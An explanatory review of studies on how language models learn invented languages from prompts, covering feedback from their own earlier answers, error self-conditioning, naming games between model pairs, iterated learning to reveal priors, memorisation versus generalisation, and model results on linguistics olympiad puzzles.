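Replacement can do the most damage. *Fas-i* is the only line that shows the ending for 180 degrees. If the model misspells it as *fas-a* in the memorisation test and the program replaces the original with that answer, *-i* disappears from the prompt and the model can no longer infer it. The researcher also has to decide what then counts as correct, because *fas-a* now matches the prompt but not the original language.

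### Which arrangement resembles a human session

None of the four matches the whole experiment by Raviv and colleagues, because it had a lesson followed by a test. A running list comes closest to the generalisation part of the test, in which participants could remember what they had just typed but nobody could correct their answers.

The match with people is still imperfect, because the prompt keeps an exact record of every answer, whereas people forget. A running list would also let a model reuse an ending it had invented. That could raise its generalisation score in a language with few rules, even though it had learned nothing more about the language.

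### Corrections that don't give the answer

Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps much less than showing it the right one. In *Talking with Oompa Loompas*, Swain, Krishnatray and colleagues (2025) had three models converse with a program that accepted only an invented language, Tinkatongue. The program replied to a valid sentence with *koro* and another sentence, and to an invalid one with *moko lira bani*. The instructions explained both signals.

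On average over ten trials, 34% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's turns were valid, compared with 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1% for GPT-4o mini. No model completed a conversation within 100 responses. Tinkatongue consists of 100 fixed three-word sentences and has no rule for making new ones, so a model could only guess or reuse sentences it had seen. The low scores are therefore not evidence that the models failed to find a rule.

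The study also reports that all three models recovered perfectly from negative feedback. But this measure equals 1.0 in every trial, including those in which a model never produced a valid sentence, so it doesn't show whether feedback helped.

### Do errors in the prompt cause more errors?

In the *muif-a* example, an error spreads because it changes the evidence about the language. Earlier mistakes might also make a model less accurate even when they leave the evidence unchanged. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no guessing. The prompt listed common five-letter words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

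Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To separate the effect of a long prompt from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones with a chosen error rate. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became, including the larger ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

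Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, and their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. For models without reasoning, showing them only the most recent turns reduced the effect of earlier errors. Asking models to check their earlier answers did not reliably help.

The effect may be weaker in a memorisation test. Models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a number, without keeping a running total. Earlier answers have more influence in a generalisation test, since they may be the only other examples of an ending. Even a reasoning model could reason correctly from a wrong earlier answer and so give another wrong answer.

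The change can also be sudden. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 models coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The models continued in a seemingly random way when the prompt contained few flips, but switched sharply to repeating the pattern when it contained more. One of the models was text-davinci-003, the version that Galke and colleagues tested. The researchers wrote these flips, but a model's own answers could have the same effect once enough of them share an ending.

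### When new labels replace the old ones

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven and colleagues wanted the language to change, so each new label for a scene replaced the old one in the prompt. In each of the game's four rounds, the two copies of Llama 3 took turns naming a scene for the other to pick out from several. A marker in the prompt showed whether the last attempt had succeeded.

The prompt left out the scene's own line, so every turn was a generalisation question, whose answer then became an example for later turns.

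Structure increased by about half a standard deviation per round on the scale that compares a language with shuffled versions of itself. The labels shared more strings of characters, but they also grew longer. The partners communicated successfully in about 70% of turns in the first round and 75% later, compared with 25% expected by chance. The improvement was not significant.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then asked the models to name all 27 scenes, including 12 that were not used in the game. More structured languages had higher generalisation scores, with a correlation of 0.735. As in the GPT-3.5 study, copying alone could explain some of this.

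Copying can also create structure when answers replace the original labels. Take two shapes and two directions with the unrelated labels *ka*, *mo*, *nu* and *pi*:

| Scene | At the start | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| shape 1, angle 0 | ka | mo |
| shape 1, angle 180 | mo | mo |
| shape 2, angle 0 | nu | pi |
| shape 2, angle 180 | pi | pi |

A program that always copies the label of the other scene with the same shape turns *ka* into *mo* and *nu* into *pi*. The language started with no structure and now has a structure score of 0.50, but only two labels are left. Llama 3's languages contain more, such as the part *pepi* for two objects. Running a copying program through the same four rounds would show how much of the rise in structure needs another explanation.

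#### Passing the language on

In a second experiment, Kouwenhoven and colleagues passed languages down six chains of eight generations. Each new pair of models learned part of the vocabulary that the previous generation had produced, then played the game again. Labels became much easier to reproduce, with most of the improvement coming after a single generation. Communication did not improve, and the share of unique labels fell from 0.707 to 0.519, or from about 19 to 14 different labels for 27 scenes.

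The fall is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046) and is based on six chains. Those chains also started above the average of 0.621 for all 15 original runs, so part of the fall could be a return to a more typical level. The structure figures also need care because the researchers passed only the more structured of each pair's two vocabularies to the next generation, which selected for structure at every step.

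People's languages can end with fewer distinct labels than the models' did. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) reanalysed the two experiments of Kirby and colleagues and found 0.14 different labels per meaning at the end of the first and 0.59 at the end of the second, in which the training material had no duplicates. The models' languages ended between these two values, but their duplicates were not removed, and the models had a partner who needed to understand them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had expected this need to preserve more distinctions, and suggest that the instruction to communicate successfully may have been too weak.

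### Does greedy decoding make repetition worse?

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the model's mistakes reinforce themselves. If the model gives two scenes the same label by mistake, the label appears twice in the prompt, which makes it more probable as the next answer. With greedy decoding, the model then keeps choosing that label, and its vocabulary shrinks.

The voting example shows why decoding could matter. After *muif-a*, the votes for the next ending are two to one in favour of *-a*. Sampling in proportion to the votes still gives the right ending a third of the time, but greedy decoding always picks *-a*, so the first answer determines all three.

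No published study appears to have tested the suspicion by running the game at different temperatures. The 2025 follow-up used greedy decoding again. Research on ordinary text supports each part of the explanation separately:

- *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that a word becomes more likely to recur the more often it has already appeared, and that the same is true of the words in Wikipedia. A model could therefore learn the tendency from its training text.
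- *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repetition strengthens itself more for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding favours exactly such sentences.
- *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found marked self-reinforcement under greedy decoding and less of it under random sampling.

These studies concern repeated words and sentences in running text, where repetition is usually a fault. In an artificial language, however, the rule requires repeating *-i* for every scene at 180 degrees. A direct test would run the game from the same starting languages with greedy decoding and with sampling, each once with the model's answers replacing the original labels and once with the original labels left in place. If the suspicion is right, greedy decoding should reduce the number of unique labels much more when the answers replace the originals than when the originals stay.

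### People as partners

*Shaping Shared Languages*, the follow-up, repeated the game with 15 pairs of people and 15 pairs made up of one person and Llama 3. People found the languages hard to learn and typed only 10.4% of the labels correctly before the game, compared with 45.3% for the model. But pairs of people improved from 51.8% successful turns in the first round to 79.8% in the last, while pairs of models hardly improved.

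People also kept more distinctions. The share of unique labels was 0.841 for people and 0.621 for the models, and people's labels were shorter. As with the models, people with more structured languages generalised more systematically (*r* = 0.826). Some people marked number by repetition, so *pufepufe* meant two green shapes.

The mixed pairs succeeded in 66.2% of turns, less often than the other pairs, but their languages had more unique and shorter labels than the model pairs' languages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to human preferences more than people adapted to the model's. A human partner therefore counteracted the loss of distinctions even though Llama 3 still used greedy decoding. This doesn't rule out greedy decoding as a cause of the loss, because people added labels to the prompt that the model might never have written.

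### What the model can look up

The effect of earlier answers also depends on how the program stores them. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, compared five kinds of memory in a signalling game between two copies of GPT-5.4 mini. The sender had to identify one of eight objects, which differed in colour, shape and size, with a short string of symbols. The receiver chose from four candidates, and both then learned the right answer. Each copy saw the last 20 of up to 200 rounds, and in four of the five versions it also had a longer-lasting memory:

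| Additional memory | Accuracy in the last 50 rounds | Structure score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared table of messages that had worked | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Private list of ten entries, edited one at a time | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| The same list plus a general note | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The shared table gave the highest accuracy but no compositional structure. The program compiled the table and both copies could read it, so they only had to look up each message. High accuracy in such a game is therefore possible with a purely holistic language. Each row averages only three runs, and the structure scores varied a lot between runs, so the order of the lower rows is uncertain.

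Without additional memory, 75% of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The receiver could often still choose correctly because it had only four candidates to choose from. The models sampled at temperature 1, so random sampling alone does not prevent objects from sharing a message.

The other memories failed in ways that could also affect a running list. Old entries stayed in the private lists after the sender had changed its messages, and they contradicted the new ones. Senders with a notebook sometimes gave an established message to a different object, which made the receiver's experience useless.

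Early mistakes were hardest to repair when there were exactly eight possible messages for the eight objects. Two objects that shared a message in the first few rounds usually kept sharing it until the end. With 25 possible messages, the notebook version reached an accuracy of 0.87, because the sender had spare messages to switch to.

A notebook improved accuracy more than a longer history did. With 64 possible messages and no additional memory, accuracy was 0.52 whether the models saw 20 or 40 rounds of history. With a notebook and only 10 rounds, it was 0.94. Talebirad and colleagues ran each setting once, so the exact figures may not replicate.

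#### Newcomers who learn from use

History matters more for a model that joins late. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) had two models treat an imaginary alien. One had access to its symptoms and the other to the treatments, and every character they sent used up time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 developed codes such as *@L12gA* under this pressure, but only if they could discuss their conventions between rounds.

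After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one partner with a newcomer that had seen the messages and actions from 0, 1, 5 or 10 rounds, but none of the discussions. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. Results varied widely between languages. In one case, a newcomer and its partner succeeded in 97.0% of rounds, compared with 84.8% for the original pair, while in another, success fell from 93.9% to 54.5%.

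Newcomers could also ask what a message meant, for example by sending "P7?". With each step up in the amount of history, they asked roughly half as many questions about expressions made of parts, such as *12s* for 12 seconds, but the number of questions about codes without parts did not change. More examples help a learner work out a part that recurs, but not an arbitrary code it hasn't seen explained.

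Llama 3.3 70B never developed a code of its own, but it could partly learn one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had invented. Inventing a language and learning one from a prompt therefore need separate tests.

### Feedback as a way to reveal a model's biases

When a model learns repeatedly from its own output, the original examples matter less and the model's biases matter more. Psychologists use this effect deliberately in iterated learning, the method behind Kirby and colleagues' experiments with chains of human learners. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that under certain conditions such a chain ends up reflecting the learners' Bayesian prior, which is what they expected before they saw any data.

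Write *h* for a hypothesis, such as a possible language, and *d* for the examples a learner sees. A learner picks a hypothesis with probability *p(h|d)* and then produces new examples with probability *p(d|h)*. If hypotheses already occur as often as the prior *p(h)* predicts, one more step leaves their frequencies unchanged:

```
probability of h' after one more step
    = sum over d of p(h'|d) × [sum over h of p(d|h) p(h)]
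    = sum over d of p(h'|d) × p(d)
    = p(h')
```

The result does not depend on the starting examples, so chains that start with different languages should end with the same mix of languages after enough steps.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied this to GPT-4, with 100 chains of 12 steps. In one task, the model saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted how many heads would come up in another 100. The program then drew ten new flips at the predicted rate for the next prompt. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, whether they began at 30%, 50% or 70%, and chains run with people do the same.

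This could reflect a belief that coins are strongly biased. A simpler possibility is that the model just repeats the proportion it saw, which would also make its predictions drift to the extremes. Once ten heads happen to come up, such a model predicts 100 heads, and the program can then draw only heads. Labels can disappear from a vocabulary in the same way, since nothing in the prompt brings back a distinction that the model has dropped.

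Zhu and Griffiths checked the priors recovered from another task, on causes and effects, against separate judgments by GPT-4. The recovered prior predicted the judgments only slightly better than a flat prior for causes that produce an effect (correlations of 0.86 and 0.85), but the gap was wider for causes that prevent one (0.79 and 0.72).

The proof assumes that each learner samples hypotheses in proportion to their probability, so Zhu and Griffiths set the temperature to 1. Kouwenhoven and colleagues instead used greedy decoding and passed on only the more structured vocabulary, so their final languages reflect both Llama 3's preferences and those two choices. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) had earlier used a similar chain to expose the expectations of BERT, an older language model.

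#### Retraining on the answers

A model's answers can also be used to train it, which changes its weights. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-weight models over ten generations, each time starting from the original weights and using text from the previous generation. A structure score for English sentences rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score avoided this fall only when the researchers kept the passages most useful to another model for tasks such as answering questions. Keeping a random 70% did not prevent it.

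It is unclear whether a chain of prompts would show the same rise and fall. But an experiment that stopped after three generations would have shown only the rise, so studies of feedback should report scores for every generation.

### When to use feedback

A researcher testing whether a model copies examples or uses a rule should ask each question independently, leaving the model's earlier answers out of the prompt. Each answer then depends on a known set of examples, and an error on one item cannot affect the next. Independent questions also suit comparisons between languages, because accumulating answers would soon make the prompts for each language differ in what the model had answered before.

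When comparing the model with people who named all the new scenes in one sitting, the researcher has reason to add a version that keeps a running list of the model's earlier answers in the prompt, alongside the version that asks each question independently. The order of the questions then matters, so each language needs several orders, and each complete session counts as one observation. Following Sinha and colleagues, the researcher can also replace the model's answers with correct ones and with deliberately wrong ones. If the score drops with the model's own answers but not with the correct ones, the drop is caused by its mistakes rather than by the longer prompt.

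Researchers study feedback itself when they want to know how a language changes with use, what a model prefers when it lacks evidence, or whether two models can agree on a code. The sample size is then the number of chains or pairs, not the number of labels they produce. Researchers should save the full prompt at every step, because they can no longer tell from the original language what the model had to learn from. They should also report the share of unique labels alongside the structure score for every round.

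## What other models and tasks show about memorisation and generalisation

Galke and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 named new scenes more systematically when the language in its prompt was more structured, and Llama 3 showed the same tendency in a naming game run by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. No published study appears to have tested a leading 2026 model on the ten languages. Researchers have tested newer models on related tasks, but the results don't all agree.

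### Plurals, word pairs and letter strings

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, repeated three classic artificial-language experiments with two OpenAI models, gpt-4o at temperature zero and the reasoning model o3-mini at low effort. They wanted to know whether the models would behave like the people in the original studies, rather than whether they would answer correctly.

The first experiment taught the plurals of nine invented nouns. Regular nouns took *-ka*, as in *mawgka*, and each exception had its own ending, such as *-po* or *-lee*. Five nouns were regular in one version and three in the other. The most common nouns were always regular, so *-ka* was the most frequent ending in both. The model read 13 short paragraphs containing the nouns, then filled in the plurals of six new ones. The table shows how often each group of learners chose *-ka*:

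| | 5 regular nouns, 4 exceptions | 3 regular nouns, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals in the lesson with *-ka* | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Adults and o3-mini used *-ka* roughly as often as it occurred in the lesson. Children seem to have relied instead on how many nouns took it. The linguist Charles Yang's tolerance principle predicts that learners accept a rule for *N* words if it has at most *N* / ln *N* exceptions. For nine nouns the limit is 4.1, so learners should accept a rule with four exceptions but not one with six. Like the children, gpt-4o used *-ka* more when there were four exceptions than when there were six, but even with four it used *-ka* less than half the time.

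Individual runs of o3-mini tended to use *-ka* either nearly always or hardly ever, as individual adults did. Ma and Xu count this as a similarity to people, but it could also come from the set-up. They later asked the model to explain its choices, so its answers were evidently part of the conversation. If the context for each question included the earlier answers, one early *-ka* could have led to more.

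The figures for gpt-4o are also less certain than they look. Its 15 runs per version used only three paragraph orders, with five runs of each, and at temperature zero, runs of the same prompt are nearly identical.

#### A model that only accepted what it had seen

The second experiment used sentences of two phrases, each made of a marker and a content word. In one version, the marker *alt* went with six content words, including *deech*, and the marker *erd* went with six others, including *hift*, so *alt deech erd hift* was correct and *alt hift erd deech* was not. The phrases could come in either order. The model received 24 correct sentences, then judged 96 more, half of them correct, without feedback.

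Neither model accepted any incorrect sentences, but o3-mini also rejected nearly all the correct ones, and gpt-4o rejected about 40% of them. In many runs, o3-mini explained that it had accepted only sentences identical to an example. The grammar allows 72 sentences (six phrases with *alt*, six with *erd*, two orders), and 24 of them were in the lesson. If the test used the other 48, exact matching would reject every correct test sentence. This is memorisation without generalisation, but it would still score 50%, because half the test sentences are incorrect.

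gpt-4o's judgments were better than its explanations. Its explanations did not identify which marker belonged with which words, but it never accepted a wrong pairing. It may have checked whether each two-word phrase occurred in the examples, which does not require knowing the two word classes. In some runs it accepted only one order of the phrases, which would explain many of the correct sentences it rejected.

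People learned the order of the words almost at once but had trouble with the pairings. They improved during the test when the markers were frequent, while neither model improved.

In the third experiment, each model judged 120 strings of letters, such as *X X V J*, and was told after each one whether it was right. Half the strings had one wrong letter. Both models became more accurate as they went on and did better on the simpler of two grammars, as people had.

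Ma and Xu conclude that how closely the models resemble people depends on the area of language, since o3-mini resembled adults on plurals and both models resembled people on letter strings. But the letter strings also came with feedback, unlike the word pairs, and that could be enough to explain why the models improved on one and not the other.

### Rules in the weights and examples in the prompt

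o3-mini's exact matching fits an older finding about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Chan and colleagues, who found that a model with 70 billion weights partly used rules, also trained small transformers from scratch to compare two places where information can be stored. They used Dasgupta and colleagues' three-example test, in which following a rule leads to one answer and judging by similarity leads to a tie, but replaced the coloured shapes with abstract items.

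A network that had learned the three examples' labels in training, and so stored them in its weights, always gave the rule's answer. Another network of the same type, given the labels in its prompt instead, split its answers evenly between the two tied labels. The second network had been trained to learn labels from prompts, but only on tasks that both strategies solve equally well.

Chan and colleagues then trained a network on prompts that could only be solved with the rule, and it went on to use the rule with new prompts too. The preference for similarity therefore came from the training tasks and is not a fixed limit of in-context learning. Making the small networks larger did not lead them to use the rule. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains enough rule-like structure to teach models to use rules, but that only large models learn this from it.

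Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, applied the same idea to instructions in pseudo-words, like those in their earlier study with Linzen. They trained a small transformer on a long series of invented languages. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network had to work out the meanings from the examples it was given. It then interpreted new instructions about as accurately as people did. Yang and colleagues later got a similar result by adding synthetic documents to a pretrained model's training, but that model's skill was narrow.

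Later work on pretrained models doesn't support the general claim that models find rules in training and copy from prompts. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) used new datasets, isolated from what the models already knew, and found that models can generalise better from the prompt than from fine-tuning in some cases. Ghosh and colleagues usually found the reverse with formal grammars. The studies differ in both models and tasks, since Chan and colleagues used small networks that had never seen language, and Ghosh and colleagues used strings that had no meanings. The 2025 study also narrowed the gap by adding inferences made in context to the fine-tuning data, which improved what the models could do with the information afterwards.

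### Combining known words in 2023

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?*, tested six models from the GPT-3 period on translating 4,785 English sentences into formulas. For example, a prompt could contain *shark* only as a single word, and the model then had to turn "The shark drew a boy" into DRAW ( SHARK , BOY , NONE ). Each prompt had ten examples, which covered almost every word in the test sentence but not the combination being tested. The models used greedy decoding, and only an exact match counted.

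An and colleagues compared examples that merely covered the words with examples that also resembled the question in structure. These are the scores of the best model, code-davinci-002:

| New combination | Words covered | Similar structure as well |
|---|---|---|
| Known word in a new role | 92.2% | 99.8% |
| Known verb in a new sentence pattern | 77.1% | 99.7% |
| Known phrase in a new position | 60.8% | 65.3% |
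| Longer chain of clauses | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| Deeper nesting of phrases | 12.3% | 26.0% |

The scores near 100% could reflect successful combination or copying. If the prompt contains a sentence with the same pattern, the model can copy its formula and swap the words. Copying doesn't work for deeper nesting, where the test sentences went far beyond any example, and even the best model mostly failed on those.

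An and colleagues found that the choice of examples mattered far more than their order, which changed the average by at most 1.5 percentage points. Russin and colleagues found a larger effect of order when they grouped related examples, but An and colleagues had already picked examples to suit each question.

When An and colleagues replaced the words in the formulas with random letters, so that *cat* became MXR instead of CAT, accuracy dropped sharply in all three models they tried. This must be partly because a model can guess CAT from *cat* but has to look up MXR in the examples. Tokenisation may have contributed too. But they also made more mistakes with the brackets and commas, which had not changed, so the unfamiliar words seem to have made the models worse at handling the structure as well.

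These scores come from models that OpenAI has long since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to the same prompts.

### A structure that models encode but don't use

In the tests so far, the prompt states the features of each item or shows how the words combine. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, removed this help. They placed 16 or 25 common, unrelated words on a hidden grid or line. A small grid could look like this:

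```
cup    fern    ink     road
salt   moon    brick   tea
wing   glove   pear    drum
hat    snow    lens    oak
```

For grids, the model got a long random walk instead of the grid itself. Each word in the walk is a neighbour of the one before, as in *cup fern moon salt wing glove moon brick*. The prompt then gave pairs like *fern → glove* and *ink → pear*, and the model had to complete *cup →*. The second word of each pair is two rows below the first, so the answer is *wing*.

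*Cup* and *wing* are never next to each other in the walk, so the model can't find the pair there. If the rule is one row down instead, the model can find the pair in the walk, and even a model that ignores the rule will sometimes be right by naming any neighbour. On this grid, 12 words have another word below them. Two of those have two neighbours, six have three and four have four, so choosing a neighbour at random gives the right answer in (2 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/4) / 12, or a third, of cases.

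Lepori and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model, examining their internal states as well as their answers. As the walk went on, the models' representations of neighbouring words generally became more alike, until they reflected the layout of the grid. Yet on the 4-by-4 grid the models answered only about 40% correctly with either rule. For the one-row-down rule, this is barely better than naming a random neighbour.

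Accuracy was much higher when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, with some models above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. In the original task, the models' representations reflected the grid less faithfully in the example pairs than in the walk. The models had encoded the layout but mostly failed to use it when the task required it.

#### Reasoning models on the same task

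Leading reasoning models of 2025 did somewhat better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 each received 1,500 steps of a walk, or 1,500 pairs of neighbours for the lines. Some answered a fair share of the questions about lines correctly, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when they had the coordinates. Telling the models that the words formed a grid helped, but they were still unreliable.

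Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better without reasoning than with it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when Lepori and colleagues cut its reasoning to 128 tokens. Newer models may well solve the grids.

These failures are consistent with Qwen3-8B's success on the endings task and with GPT-3.5's *fas-huif*. In those tests, each line of the prompt states the attribute values, which is like giving the coordinates in the grid task. The hard part of the grid task is discovering the attributes.

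In one of their simpler experiments, Lepori and colleagues asked the open models only for a valid next word in the walk. The models nearly always gave one when the walk was at the start of their own reply, so that the answer followed immediately. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message, even though their internal states reflected the grid equally well. A chat template can therefore make it look as if a model hasn't learned something when it has. This may partly explain why Llama 3 reproduced so few labels in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' study.

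### Linguistics olympiads in 2026

The best recent evidence on leading models comes from puzzles about real languages at the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. As in a generalisation test, the answers combine parts from the examples in new ways.

In 2025, a doctoral student tried GPT-5 Pro on that year's problems. The answer to the title question of yongzx (2025), in *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, was no. A year later the result was different. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, ran models on the five individual problems of the 2026 olympiad, which had been kept secret, and members of the official jury marked five sets of answers without knowing which system had written them:

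| System | Jury score | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| Winner of a contest for small models | 5.9 | 19.8 |
| Eleventh in the same contest | 2.5 | 14.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth among 255 contestants. According to the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Bucharest 2026*, 14 of them won gold. A gold medal required 70 points and a silver 58.4. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol came third in the automatic scoring, with 52.2, but its answers did not go to the jury. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2, so the best models can now do at least this well.

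The automatic score combines exact match with partial credit for shared strings of characters. It ranked the five systems in the same order as the jury but gave the weak ones too much credit, because fragments of the right words earned points, while the jury also required an explanation of the rules.

#### Where the models still differed from students

The jury noticed that students usually build one compact analysis of the whole problem, whereas models often reason from one question to the next. In several answers, Gemini wrongly explained how one language forms its colour words, but it gave the right explanation when a question asked about this directly. Some of the inconsistency may have come from the set-up, because the researchers asked the models for a separate explanation for each question, while students write a single solution.

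A different weakness is harder to attribute to the prompt. In the problem on Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, some students identified the part *-a-*, which appears in verbs about the less recent past, but no model did. A test with a compositional language should detect this kind of failure to identify a recurring part.

Small models had more trouble writing words than understanding them. The ten best entries in the contest did better at translating from Komnzo into English than at any other task, yet none got a single Komnzo translation exactly right. They could evidently recognise some of the parts but not put them together.

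#### The same model with different settings

The contest also shows how much the settings can matter. The winner scored 19.8 and the organisers' baseline scored 9.4, both with the same 14-billion-weight model. Each entry had to run on one modest graphics chip within 30 minutes.

Leading teams switched off the repetition penalty, a decoding setting that makes a model less likely to repeat text. Even the default value of 1.05 can cause errors, because the languages in the problems often repeat characters. The penalty could also cause errors in an artificial-language test, where the model has to reuse labels and endings from the prompt. A researcher running an open model should set it to 1.0, which turns it off, and report the value.

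Sánchez and colleagues compared runs by the same team with and without a given technique. Taking the most common of several answers raised scores by 2.1 points on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered them by 1.6 points, and asking for answers in JSON lowered them by 4.7. According to the organisers' summary, reasoning used up the time limit and buried the final answer in other text, so this result is better evidence about small models under time pressure than about reasoning in general.

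### Why other puzzle scores look different

Some recent results are worse. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) gave three models 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. On the puzzles each model attempted, Gemini 3 Flash got 74.7% of answers exactly right, GPT-5.4 got 43.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 39.7%. Human contestants averaged 48.4%.

GPT-5.4 fell short of students in a national contest, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached gold level in the international one, but the models and settings differed. Majmudar and Filatova sent each puzzle once, with all its questions in one prompt and the provider's default settings, and did not test extended reasoning. The jury also gave credit for correct explanations, which exact-match scoring does not.

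Small sets of puzzles also make results harder to interpret. In *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026), GPT-5 scored 4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on matching puzzles at the same stage for one combination of topics, but each score is an average over only two puzzles.

#### Prior knowledge of the language

Models may also know something about a language before they see the puzzle. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translation to and from 21 existing constructed languages. Models did better when the vocabulary came from natural languages, as it does in Esperanto. A high score on such a language therefore partly reflects familiarity with its words.

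Sánchez and colleagues removed each language's name and all background information from the 2026 olympiad problems. Claude Opus 4.8's automatic score fell from 60.1 to 57.2. Automatic scores were lower here because they did not clean up the format of the answers. Neither this drop nor the average drop across models was statistically significant, but with only five problems the uncertainty is large. The interval for Claude Opus 4.8 runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 10.

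The only clear effect was in Yélî Dnye, where seven models lost an average of 5.8 points. The language's name contains part of an answer, because one question required the word *dnye*, which means "language".

#### Deleting an example the model needs

A model may also have seen the solutions to published puzzles in training. Majmudar and Filatova looked for signs of this by deleting from each puzzle the one example whose removal affected the most questions. A question counted as affected if it needed a word that appeared in no other example. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, only one sentence contained *hoti* ("is"), and two questions needed that word. The models were instructed to write "N/A" if they lacked the information to answer.

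They rarely did, and their scores changed little. Gemini 3 Flash went from 74.7% to 70.4%, GPT-5.4 from 43.3% to 41.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 39.7% to 31.1%. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well after a deletion that it separately judged to make the puzzle unsolvable. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%.

Majmudar and Filatova mention recall from training as one possible explanation but don't claim to have proved it. Most questions in a puzzle don't depend on the deleted example, so deleting it can't lower the average score much. Each model had only one attempt at each version, so the rise on the Cherokee puzzle could be chance.

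Another explanation, which matters more for invented languages, is that a model can rebuild a missing word from parts it knows. The method treats a word as lost if the whole word is missing from the prompt, so it would count a question that needs *muif-i* as unanswerable even if *muif-a* and *fas-i* remained. A model that answered correctly would be using a rule rather than recalling the word.

With an artificial language, a researcher can withhold every example of a word part, such as an ending, rather than just a whole word. If the researcher removes the only line that shows the ending for 180 degrees and the model still writes *pok-i* for shape 3 at that angle, the model has either guessed the ending or learned it elsewhere. If this happens repeatedly across several endings, the labels are probably less new to the model than the researcher thought.
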